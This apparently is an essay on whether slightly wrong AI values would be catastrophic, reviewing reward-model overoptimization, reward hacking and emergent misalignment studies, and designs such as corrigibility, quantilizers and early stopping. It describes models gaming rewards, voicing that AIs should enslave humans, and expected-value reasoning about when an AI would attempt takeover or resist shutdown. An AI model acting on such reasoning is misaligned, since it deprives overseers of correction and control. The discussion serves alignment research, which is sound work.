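One of their examples involves the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. (The gold score is less erratic when averaged over many questions.)

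Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is itself a proxy with errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. If optimization exploits errors that the proxy model and the gold model share, the gold score won't show the damage.

### How far true reward falls

The same rise and fall occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when the gold score is replaced by the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to reference answers. Models trained this way often err by favoring long answers. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimization and may have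 made it worse, so removing one known error doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will do less harm with the remaining errors.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the OpenAI experiment, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

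Their theory explains why growth is slow. Suppose that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The average gain over an ordinary answer is then at most:

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1 and no tight limit on divergence, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

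But optimization can have little room to improve results without making them worse. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy gives each answer the average true reward that the comparisons imply. An answer that nobody has compared with anything gets the overall average. Optimizing this proxy therefore doesn't favor such answers, and in expectation the results are never worse than at the start. A trained network might instead give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, and then optimization can do harm.

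Recent training runs provide examples of this:

- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept exploiting this until training collapsed.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. The agent collected these points while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its answers didn't help, because the rewards themselves were the problem.
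- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training in which models earn points for meeting a list of written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The proxy score then kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A system whose performance falls from a peak can still be better than it was before training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives clearer evidence of harm because it compares the result with a sensible starting policy. It tests four fairly realistic tasks and one simple grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, but an agent that optimized the proxy ended up with significantly less true reward than the starting policy.

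| Experiment | What the system optimized | What happened to the true measure | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | A small reward model | Rose, then fell, and would end up below 0 if the formulas kept holding | The original model's average |
| *Rubric Dropout*, medicine | A list of criteria | Fell by about 3 points | Its peak |
| *Rubric Dropout*, science | A list of criteria | Fell by 22 points | Its peak |
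| *What Broke & Why* | Points for searching, citing and formatting | Fell by about 7 points, a quarter of its earlier level | An earlier level |
| *Correlated Proxies* | Simplified rewards in five tasks | Fell significantly in all five | A sensible starting policy |

Five out of five is weaker support for the fragility step than it sounds, because three of the tasks (traffic, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring) came from earlier research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The researchers chose them because they were known examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often a correlated proxy leads to harm.

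The proxies also weren't always close to the true reward. In the version of the pandemic task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and the proxy leaves it out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers this kind of omission, but the values of a government that ignored political cost completely would be more than slightly wrong. In the paper's version of the traffic task, the proxy replaces commuting time with speed. Higher speeds usually go with shorter commutes, but a system could raise the average speed on a highway by keeping other cars from joining it. This proxy seems closer to the true reward, at least in ordinary traffic.

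*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods such as best-of-N. This can't be true of every proxy, because more selection keeps helping when true value and error are independent and normally distributed. The experiments therefore show that at least some errors of trained proxies are larger for worse answers, or lie outside the range of the training data, as Gao and colleagues suspect. The theorems about extreme selection could not establish this. The finding supports a mild version of the fragility step, in which strong optimization of a learned proxy often loses some of the value it first gained and sometimes does net harm.

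### When a little training changes a lot

*Emergent misalignment* is a different kind of sensitivity from value fragility, though the two are easy to confuse. Jan Betley and colleagues, who named it in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave the user code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

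Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic similarly found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior.

These experiments show that a narrow change in training can produce a broad change in an AI's values, but the fragility step is about whether a small change in values produces a large change in the world. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence about the errors that training leaves, P(d), rather than the loss they cause, L(d). A model that recommends enslaving people has values that are far more than slightly wrong, and everyone already agrees that optimizing them would be bad.

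The experiments weaken the hope that training reliably leaves only small errors, because training a model on an apparently limited task can produce a large one. They also raise a doubt about the standard picture of a near miss. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that keeps nearly all human values but loses one, such as boredom. In Betley's experiment, many kinds of behavior changed together, as if the model had moved toward a generally worse character. If errors usually come in groups like this, an AI with many slightly shifted values may be a more realistic case than one that lacks only boredom.

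### Learned faces

Katja Grace draws a comparison with learned faces to suggest that values learned from examples would also come out close enough. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she adds that even a written list of values might come out fairly close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. A future based on slightly wrong values might then be recognizable to us as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one possible. Grace offers this as a guess about a question that needs evidence.

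A commenter replies that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. The reply has force because a maximizer uses a learned model differently from a face generator. A face generator *samples* from its model, which means it draws outputs at random with the probabilities that the model assigns. Most of its outputs therefore resemble the examples it learned from. A maximizer searches for the input that gets the highest score, and that input may resemble none of the examples.

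A model's typical samples can differ from its most probable output even if the model has no errors. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and each independently has a 60% chance of being black and a 40% chance of being white. A typical sample has about 600 black pixels. The most probable image is entirely black, but its probability is about 10^−222, so no one would ever see it in a sample. Someone could correctly judge the model to be accurate from its samples and still learn almost nothing about what a maximizer would produce.

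Errors widen the difference between sampling from a model and searching for what it scores highly. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a network fail, for all kinds of neural networks. Their own experiment uses best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 1, the system samples a single answer. As N grows, it searches harder for a high score, and after a point the answers get worse. The damage may be gradual because every candidate is something the language model would occasionally have said anyway.

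So the face analogy doesn't settle whether value is fragile, and neither does the reply, which appeals to maximization and so applies only to AIs that maximize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates consequentialist objectives, which are based on the outcomes an agent causes, from deontological ones, which are based directly on its actions. Training an AI to imitate human actions uses a deontological objective. An AI that mostly does what a thoughtful person would do in its place is a bit like the face generator, and Grace's argument is much stronger for it than for an AI that searches every possible future for the highest score.

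### Other people's ideal futures

No two people care about exactly the same things to the same degree, so each person's values are slightly wrong by anyone else's standards. In an earlier essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith uses this to question the fragility step. The Goodhart argument behind that step has no stated minimum for the difference in values, so it seems to apply to people too. If it does, a future that your neighbor optimized without limit would be almost worthless to you. If it doesn't, something protects you from your neighbor's slightly different values, and we should ask whether it could also protect you from an AI's.

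Carlsmith gives examples that make the first option uncomfortable. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a perfect life inside a simulation. Yudkowsky uses these preferences to illustrate how value could be lost. If the friends would keep them after reflection, then they are in effect paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Two people who both want to maximize pleasure might reject each other's universes because they have slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure. A person might even have to fear their own future self, because reading a book or falling in love can change what they care about. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says it isn't Yudkowsky's view either.

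One commenter compares AI with population growth, which adds agents with different values and reduces each existing person's share of power, yet doesn't seem to make existing people worse off. The commenter concludes that an argument against AI that also counts against ordinary population growth must be wrong somewhere. This is a good objection to the claim that any powerful agent with different values is a threat. It is much weaker against the fragility step, because a newborn child doesn't gain the power to optimize the universe.

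Carlsmith similarly argues that people with different values have lived together under laws, incentives and limits on power, so they mostly haven't had to find out what anyone would do as an all-powerful dictator. Our judgment that other people's ideal futures would be good is therefore an intuition about a case nobody has observed. It is some evidence, since people know a lot about each other, but it is much weaker than a measurement.

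The second option is more useful because we can ask what the protection might be. Suppose two people care about both happiness and beauty, but one gives beauty half as much weight as the other does. With the doubling costs in Neth's example, each loses between 2% and 3% of the possible value if the other decides everything. But if each wants resources only for their own family, and value is linear in resources, each loses all of it. So the loss depends on how values differ as well as how much.

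| What might protect people from each other | Could it apply to an AI? |
|---|---|
| They value the same features, with different weights and diminishing returns | Yes, if training omits no important feature |
| They partly want others to get what those others want | Yes, if the AI understands correctly what people want |
| Their personal wants need only limited resources | Perhaps, but the AI would have to have no unlimited wants that compete with people's |
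| They have similar bodies, genes and brains | Hardly, though an AI can learn from human culture |
| They don't have unlimited power | Only while people or other AIs can keep it in check |

On the third row, Carlsmith asks why we shouldn't give an AI limited wants too, if they protect people from each other. A defender of the fragility step can answer that people get these protections from being human, and developers don't know how to build them in. The defender may be right, but is now making an argument about training and has given up the claim that every small difference in values is ruinous.

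The first row also shows that calling people "slightly different" can hide large disagreements. Someone who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible would agree with someone who cares only about suffering on most everyday choices, such as whether to treat a painful disease. But they would disagree about a universe with an enormous amount of happiness and a little suffering, because the second person would prefer an empty one. Measured by the largest difference at any state, their values are far apart. If each is horrified by the other's ideal future, that isn't evidence about values that are close everywhere.

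### Whether people would agree after reflection

A common answer to Carlsmith's dilemma is that most people would reach nearly the same values if they could think for long enough with full information. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He is more hopeful about small variations on a single person, but that guess covers far less than all of humanity.

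Such agreement would shrink the differences between people without changing how much harm a given difference does. You might expect to like your neighbor's ideal future because small differences in values do little harm, or because the two of you would end up with the same values. Only the first explanation counts against the fragility step, and we can't tell which is right from an intuition about the final result.

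Reflection might also increase disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through familiar stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. People built their theories to fit the same everyday cases, so the theories mostly agree about those, but they recommend very different things in extreme cases. If reflection means turning everyday intuitions into a consistent theory and applying it to every case, people might end up disagreeing more than they did at the start. They might instead reject a theory when they saw what it recommended in extreme cases, and nobody knows which would be more common.

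Similar uncertainty applies to AIs. Nate Soares expects that the first AIs will be a mess of conflicting drives, and that their final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but doesn't correct its values in the same way. Carlsmith points out that both claims seem just as true of people. People may start with values closer to each other's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown how close values must be to avoid catastrophe.

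If reflection matters this much, testing a trained AI's present values might not reveal the values it will eventually optimize. Reflection could make a small error in an AI's values large, or shrink a large one. Emergent misalignment shows that values can change a lot during further training, but it isn't an example of an AI revising its values through reflection.

### Much stronger optimization

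None of this evidence comes from an agent that can rearrange the world. Picking the best of 60,000 answers supplies about 16 bits of selection, equivalent to about 16 yes-or-no choices. Settling the thousand yes-or-no questions from the earlier example would take 1,000 bits. The gap is so large that we can infer very little about selection at 1,000 bits from results at 16.

The railway example shows that a weak test can mislead. Researchers who could test only up to power 1 would have measured a loss of 0.01 and might have concluded that the error was harmless, even though it destroys nearly all the value at power 50. But they would also find an equally small loss if value really were robust, as it is when people value the sum of a hundred features and the proxy omits one that can't fall below zero.

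Theory alone doesn't settle whether slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under conditions it describes as natural, virtually any consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. If those conditions hold, the modest losses in today's experiments are not reassuring, but experiments on reward models can't show whether they hold for a future AI. "Virtually any" also leaves exceptions, and a defender of fragility would have to show that slightly wrong values aren't among them.

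Stronger systems might also fail in new ways. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that were. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimization to get worse as AI agents work for longer on their own.

Proxies will also improve, but better data may not improve them fast enough. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the divergence that a proxy can safely support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the divergence means roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Someone who started with 300,000 comparisons would need about 90 billion, many of them about situations no person has ever seen.

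## How hard an agent optimizes and whether it can be corrected

Slightly wrong values cause the loss that the fragility step predicts only if the agent acting on them is powerful enough to reshape the world, pushes those values to an extreme, and keeps going when people object. An AI that doesn't meet all three conditions might cause only limited damage, however fragile value is.

### The agent in the standard picture

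In 2024 Carlsmith pointed out that the usual image of a misaligned AI, a paperclip maximizer, includes assumptions that don't follow from the AI having wrong values.

| A paperclip maximizer | How another AI could differ |
|---|---|
| Maximizes one value function that never changes | It could follow rules about its own actions |
| Gets twice as much value from twice the resources | It could get 99% of what it wants from a small amount |
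| Cares equally about all future times | It could care only about finishing today's task |
| Controls the world | People or other AIs could be able to stop it |

Yudkowsky has defended the first assumption by arguing that agents without consistent preferences are easy to exploit. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Carlsmith doubts that we can infer much about real AIs from this. An agent might refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Its preferences at each moment can be consistent even though it isn't minimizing its lies over time. This may put it at some disadvantage, but the disadvantage could be small, just as people who want to succeed often gain more from learning public speaking than from making their preferences consistent.

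The second assumption is harder to dismiss. An AI with many goals will eventually spend most of its resources on whichever goal can absorb the most, so one goal whose value grows linearly with resources may be enough to make it want the resources of whole galaxies. But Carlsmith notes that we would still need a reason to think the AI has such a goal.

The paperclip example also makes it hard to see how hard an AI must optimize before slightly wrong values become catastrophic. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people value, because paperclips have almost nothing to do with what people value. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong idea of each. In ordinary situations, it would mostly act like an AI with the right idea of them. It might have to search far beyond those situations before its behavior became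 very different, and nobody has worked out how far.

### The motive for taking control

Fragility is about what an AI would do if it controlled the world. Whether it would try to take control is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how easy taking control would be.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and the best future it can get without an attempt at N. If it cares only about these outcomes, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is greater than N. An AI that expects 0.99 from a future run by people would need to be more than 99% sure of success, but if it expects only 0.05, a 6% chance is enough.

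When a takeover is almost certain to succeed, fragility hardly affects an AI's decision to attempt it. An AI that likes the human future 99% as much as its own might still take over to get the last 1%. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could apply even to an AI with exactly the right values, since it might run the future slightly better than people who make mistakes and fight each other. People might then be happy with the result despite having lost control.

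When success is uncertain, fragility can matter through its effect on N. If the AI's values differ slightly from human values, and people will also use advanced technology to optimize hard for what they want, the AI may regard the human future as nearly worthless, because human values are slightly wrong by its standards. N is then low, and a risky attempt becomes attractive.

Other motives can outweigh that attraction. The AI might dislike the steps involved, such as deceiving or killing people, or it might care about something it can get soon by cooperating. People can also try to raise N by credibly promising the AI some of what it wants. If that raised N from 0.05 to 0.5, the AI would need a 50% chance of success instead of 5%. So even if value is fragile, people may be able to influence whether an AI with slightly wrong values tries to take over.

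### Many agents with different values

Many people find fragility less worrying if power is divided among many agents, even if none has exactly the right values. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If each agent takes part of the universe and optimizes it, the result might be regions of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which are no better for people than paperclips alone. Sophisticated agents might also agree on a single combined goal and then act like one agent with slightly wrong values.

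He considers a few reasons for hope. With many agents, one is more likely to have the right values, but the chance may still be tiny if those values have to be exactly right. Competition might also stop each agent from getting the last few percent of what it wants, and perhaps the worst effects of optimization come from pursuing those last few percent, though he has trouble thinking of a convincing example. Something good may also come from agents having to deal with each other, as it often does among people, but someone would need to explain why the result would be good for those without power.

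Dividing power among AIs has a clearer effect on their motive for takeover. Suppose a hundred AIs have to cooperate to take over and would split the universe equally. If each values resources linearly, and controlling the whole universe is worth 1, success is worth only 0.01 to each of them. An AI that expects 0.05 from a future run by people has no reason to join, even if success is certain. Dividing power could therefore make a takeover less likely without making its result any better.

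### AIs that follow instructions

Yudkowsky distinguishes two aims for AI developers. A *sovereign* AI has values so exactly right that people could safely let it optimize the galaxies with no way to stop it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but accepts correction and shutdown. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith grants the fragility step for AIs with long-term goals, but thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He argues that this kind of AI can tolerate more error.

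His main example compares two AIs. One refuses to lie, even when lying would bring it more power. The other is the same except that it cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in unusual cases. The second AI has slightly wrong values, but it is still safe if schmonesty rules out the dangerous lies it actually has a chance to tell. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about whether a strange hypothetical case counts as lying. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, that disagreement is a reason to be a little less sure of Bob, but not to expect him to lie.

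Carlsmith thinks rules like these tolerate error because an agent uses them to reject actions, not as a goal to maximize. An image classifier with a rather strange concept of a cat can still classify most photos of cats correctly. Errors matter much more in a search for the highest score, as with learned faces. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action.

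Even an AI that tried to take the most "schmonest" action available might behave oddly without being dangerous. Long-term goals give an agent a reason to seek power, because power helps achieve almost any of them, but a preference for actions with a certain property doesn't by default.

To extend the fragility step to corrigible AIs, someone would therefore have to show that a slight error in an AI's rules probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power, even though the AI behaves perfectly in training. Carlsmith hasn't seen an argument for this comparable to the one about long-term goals. That is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from imperfect training alone, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is robust, and he says he is open to arguments that it isn't.

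### Finding a permitted route

The comparison with classifying photos works best if nothing is searching for the classifier's mistakes. An AI with a long-term goal and a set of rules has a reason to look for a plan that achieves the goal and that the rules allow. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbor* problem. For example, an AI told not to lie may find a way to take over using only true statements.

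A simple calculation shows how much the search matters. Suppose the AI's rules wrongly allow 0.1% of rogue plans, independently of each other. If the AI considers only one such plan, the chance that its rules allow it is 0.1%. If it can search through 100, the chance that they allow at least one is about 10%. With 10,000 plans, it is more than 99.99%. (The errors might well be related. If one general rule covers all the plans, it could block all of them or none.)

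Carlsmith points out that even an AI with exactly the ethical rules people would want it to have could find a takeover plan that breaks none of them. The weight the AI gives the rules also matters. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when enough power is at stake, while one that gives it too much may become too afraid of breaking it to be useful.

Carlsmith's answer relies partly on limiting what the AI can do. Better security and closer monitoring leave fewer routes to a takeover, and imperfect rules may be good enough when only a few remain. This approach is more realistic for AIs of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence. He hopes those intermediate AIs can do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence to reject power if its motives are strange, and he wants people to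 avoid having to do so.

### Long-range goals and resistance to correction

Developers could avoid much of the problem by building AIs that care only about the near future, but customers will want AIs that can run a business or a research program for years. Carlsmith considers this demand the most serious reason to expect AIs with long-term goals. But he argues that an AI can work toward a result ten years away without caring about what happens after that. It could also pursue the result only because someone told it to, and stop when told. Some useful jobs, such as monitoring other AIs, don't require long-term goals at all.

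But the conflict remains for AIs that do have such tasks. An AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law will sometimes be able to make more by breaking it. It will also make less if someone shuts it down. For the AI to stay safe, its instructions have to include limits such as obeying the law and allowing shutdown, and it has to care about those limits enough to keep to them.

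Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better aim for now than a sovereign one, but they expect attempts to build a corrigible AI to fail. They think an AI's many strange drives will probably include at least one that no amount of resources can satisfy. They also think a superintelligence will constantly face situations unlike its training, because its intelligence gives it new options, so good behavior in training would be weak evidence about what it does later.

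Carlsmith objects that one such drive needn't decide what the AI does. It would do so only if taking over were very easy for the AI, and if there are real obstacles, other motives can outweigh it. He also thinks developers may be able to increase an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. That would reduce the difference between training and use, though the AI would still face some choices for the first time.

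Yudkowsky no longer relies much on the claim that near misses are catastrophic. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that he and Soares don't press this fragility thesis very hard in their book because, with current technology, "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI's values to be roughly right in some respects on the training data, but he expects the outcome they rank highest to be far from what people hoped for. If that is his main reason for pessimism, his case depends more on how large the errors left by training are than on whether tiny errors are fatal.

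### Quantilizers

Another approach is to let an AI have slightly wrong goals but limit how hard it optimizes for them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by its own value function and chooses at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base probabilities.

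This limits how much harm it can do on average:

1. When q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1% of the base distribution.
2. Restricting the choice to that 1% makes each action in it 100 times as likely as before, and makes every other action impossible.
3. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. No probability has risen by more than a factor of 100, so expected harm hasn't either.

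A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If a person acting normally would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds for any value function, even one that assigns a very high value to the worst possible state.

In the railway example, suppose a signaller sends both trains straight 90% of the time, causes a crash one time in a million, and otherwise turns one train. The AI's faulty values rank the crash first, so a maximizer always crashes the trains. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the top 1% of the signaller's choices. That 1% includes every crash, but crashes make up only one ten-thousandth of it, and in the rest both trains go straight. The quantilizer's expected true value is just under 0.90, slightly better than the signaller's average of at most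 0.88.

MIRI reports that no other method with the same limit on harm as a quantilizer scores higher on the AI's own value function. A quantilizer may also avoid a problem with AIs that aim only for a good enough result, which is that they might build a maximizer to get it. If building a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it.

### What quantilizers can't guarantee

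The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a person has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit for q = 0.01 is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A low base risk is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is no more than one in a million, people would need about three million trials without a catastrophe, and they can't run those trials if the catastrophe is the end of civilization.

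The same arithmetic limits the benefits. If a person has a one in a million chance of proposing a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. Lowering q raises that maximum but weakens the limit on harm by the same factor. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer applies less than 7 bits of selection, compared with about 16 for choosing the best of 60,000 answers. It is better suited to tasks people can already do fairly well than to tasks that need a plan no person would think of.

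Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with about 1% for the person. The problem gets worse when a harmful plan combines separate steps. Suppose a plan has three steps and a person would take each one independently 1% of the time, completing the plan one time in a million. If the AI ranks each of these steps above the alternatives and quantilizes at every step with q = 0.01, it completes the plan every time. Applying q once to the whole plan would keep the risk to one in 10,000.

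*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of problems that involve a series of decisions. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. Choosing a safe base distribution for a long series of actions is a separate problem. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

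Developers would also have to find a way to train a quantilizer, which a reply in Forethought's newsletter calls an open problem. The reply's author prefers AIs that value each extra unit of resources less than the last, which makes them averse to risk. Unlike quantilizing, this approach changes what an AI wants rather than how it chooses, so the AI can still be a maximizer.

### Updating the goal

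People could instead let the AI optimize but keep changing its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work when the proxy can include only some of the features people value. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of budget from a slight increase in that feature. The proxy should include the features with the highest sensitivity, and people should replace it when other features come to have the highest sensitivity.

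The table applies this to Neth's example of happiness and beauty, in which each extra unit takes twice as much to produce as the last. The AI starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, and its proxy can include only one of the two goods.

| Happiness | Beauty | True value | Sensitivity of happiness | Sensitivity of beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
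| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.08 | 1.44 |

At the start, happiness is the right proxy, even though it omits beauty. True value rises until the two sensitivities are equal. If people stop the AI or change the proxy then, they keep the gain. If they don't check until happiness reaches 4, the gain is gone, and after that the world is worse than when the AI started. So the AI has to change the world slowly enough for people to respond before the gain is lost.

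The proof also requires the AI to waste nothing, so any resources it takes from beauty must go to happiness. A wasteful AI could raise its proxy score by destroying a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. Against the worst possible AI of that kind, people can't guarantee themselves any gain, and the best they can do is switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger guarantee for an AI that can hold every omitted feature constant. People can then reach the best possible state by repeatedly building the proxy from the most and least sensitive features. The AI moves resources from things that matter less to things that matter more and leaves everything else alone. The proof assumes diminishing returns and the Compactness condition. Holding the omitted features constant may also be very hard, because people may not know all of them.

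Neth objects that to find the sensitivities this method needs, people have to measure how true value responds to each feature in each new state. They used a proxy because they lacked those measurements, and if they had them, they might not need a proxy.

### Stopping early

Neth considers a less demanding method he calls "chill optimization". People give the AI the best proxy they can build and watch whether things are getting better or worse overall. When true value starts to fall, they stop the AI, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know the direction of the change, not its size or how much each feature contributed. In the table, they would stop soon after the AI passed 3.32 units of happiness.

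This doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since true value might fall from the start. It can also be hard to tell whether true value is rising or falling, because some effects of optimization take years to appear, and features are often left out of the proxy because people can't measure them well. If things get worse, people still have to find out why. Unrelated events, such as a natural disaster or good luck, could hide whether an AI is doing good or harm.

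The method also works much better for gradual losses than for sudden ones. In the happiness example, people have time to notice that beauty is disappearing, but at the railway junction, the first visible fall in true value is the crash. If an AI seized power in a single step, people would not learn that its proxy had failed until they could no longer stop it.

Updating an AI's goal and stopping the AI both require it to let people intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say developers have to make sure the AI doesn't obstruct changes to its goal. Neth says the AI has to let people switch it off, which it might not do, but he thinks getting it to accept this is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world.
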